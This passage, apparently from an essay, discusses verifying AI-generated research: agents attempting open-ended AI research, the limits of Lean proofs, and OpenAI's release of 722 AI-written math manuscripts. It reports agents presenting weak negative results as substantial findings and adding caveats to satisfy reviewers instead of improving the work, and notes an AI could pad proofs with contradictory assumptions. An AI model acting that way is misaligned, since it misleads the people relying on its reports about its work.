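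More recent models can also run the experiments themselves. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers reviewed the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

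The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions that closely resembled those of the original authors. They went wrong mainly in testing, where they dismissed promising hypotheses after trying them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented these weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

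The agents also asked automated judges to review their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, the judges never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. So the judges were fairly good at spotting that something was wrong, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of improving the research.

A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. But the study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Blind review avoids this bias, and a few AI-written papers have passed it. Kirgis and colleagues object that a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Conference review is also unreliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would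 be rejected if they were reviewed again.

### What a Lean proof certifies

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Lean is a programming language in which people, and now models, write mathematical statements and proofs to be checked this way. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in use, barring a bug in Lean itself, so nobody has to judge whether any step looks convincing.

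Lean can't determine whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean returns 0 whenever the ordinary answer would be negative, so Lean will accept a proof that 2 − 3 = 0. Someone who doesn't know this convention can write a formal statement that means something other than what they intended. A theorem's conditions can also contradict one another. Anything can be proved about a number that is both even and odd, because no such number exists.

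In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) mentions inconsistent assumptions of this kind as one way an AI could make a proof look better than it is, and adds that each extra axiom makes a proof much harder to trust. Running several independently written checkers reduces the risk of bugs. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic did this in November 2026 for its proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. But using three checkers instead of one doesn't help if the proof is of the wrong statement.

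A dispute about physics shows how much can depend on what a theorem states. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had proved that pure Yang–Mills theory exists, which it described as part of one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The theory underlies much of particle physics. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official description of the problem rules out the weak kind of existence OpenAI established, unless the proof also establishes further properties. The post is hostile to OpenAI, but its objection could hold even if every line of the Lean code is correct. Only people who understand the problem can settle whether the theorem answers it.

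A Lean proof also doesn't certify the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the formal proof is correct, but a student who took Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the written proof would learn the wrong factorisation.

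Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five, so the code doesn't support the lemma as written. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore has better support than the paper's argument, whose intermediate steps still need the usual checking.

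Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case. Such a limit, like the undecidability of consistency in first-order logic, doesn't rule out checking particular cases, so people can still compare a given paper with its code.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, each with a formal proof. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

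### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

About a third of the results had a formal proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42 per cent of the main results. The figures may differ because OpenAI has been adding formal proofs, or because the outlets counted different things. OpenAI warned that some of the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

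Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims or clarify assumptions. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit had found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error. Nobody has checked all the other manuscripts, so three withdrawals out of 722 don't imply an error rate of 0.4 per cent.

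Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help others judge how often it succeeds.

At least one of the October claims has received further support. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists the claim that the work needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices grows with *n* by an exponent of at most 9/4, or 2.25. In November, OpenAI published a proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25, and Root.cz reports that the main claim has a Lean formalisation. If both papers use the same model of computation, the November result implies the October one. Confirming the unformalised results will probably take much longer. According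 to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, thought only seven were relevant, and found only one that had been through Lean.

Readers could not use plausible style to choose which manuscripts to check, because some manuscripts lacked it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. A journal editor applying the usual standards would have rejected these papers whether or not their theorems were true.

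OpenAI used about three hours of computing per result, at the rate of its ChatGPT Pro service, and left much of the checking to other people. If each manuscript took a week to check, one expert would need about 14 years for all 722. Formalisation can shift much of this work to machines, and it is quickly getting faster. Anthropic needed 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and said in November that it could do it in 30 hours. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. The testing calculation supports his view, because once a machine can check a proof quickly, mathematicians have little reason to spend time guessing which unchecked proofs are right, though they would still have to read the formal statements.

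### Fiction, brainstorming and drafts

Some uses don't require testing the proposal because truth isn't the aim. A novelist could give the false pasta note to a character who is always confidently wrong. Aristotle advised poets to prefer a plausible impossibility to an implausible possibility, and coherence matters more in a story than whether the events could have happened. But fiction can still contain claims that readers take as fact, so someone writing a historical novel about Verdun should check the date of the battle.

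In brainstorming, the truth of a suggestion may not matter, or may matter only later. If someone asks a model for boat names, she can pick one she likes because there is nothing to check. If she asks why the boat's engine keeps stalling, each suggestion is a hypothesis in Peirce's sense. She can start with the ones that are easiest to test without believing any of them, although the real cause may be missing from a list that looks complete.

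Magnus doubts that this approach extends to having a chatbot write an early draft for someone to edit for accuracy, as people often suggest. He says that his own rough drafts distinguish what he is reporting from what he is guessing, but that a chatbot's drafts don't. An editor must therefore either believe or check each claim in a generated draft, so the original problem of deciding what to believe remains.

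Suppose a draft contains 40 factual claims and each takes three minutes to check. An editor who wrote the draft herself and knows that she guessed at eight of the claims needs 24 minutes to check those eight, but if a model wrote it and she can't tell which claims are guesses, she needs two hours to check them all. Even if the model is usually right, a draft with so many claims will probably still contain an error. She will also reread the claims with each revision, and repetition tends to make claims seem truer.

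This is a good objection to using generated drafts of factual writing without checking them, but the drafts may still be worth having. Checking a draft for two hours may take less time than writing it, and links to sources can make the checking faster. The editor can also ask the model for an outline or a list of questions and fill in the facts from her own sources. A poor outline wastes some of her time, but it doesn't leave her with a page of unchecked claims.
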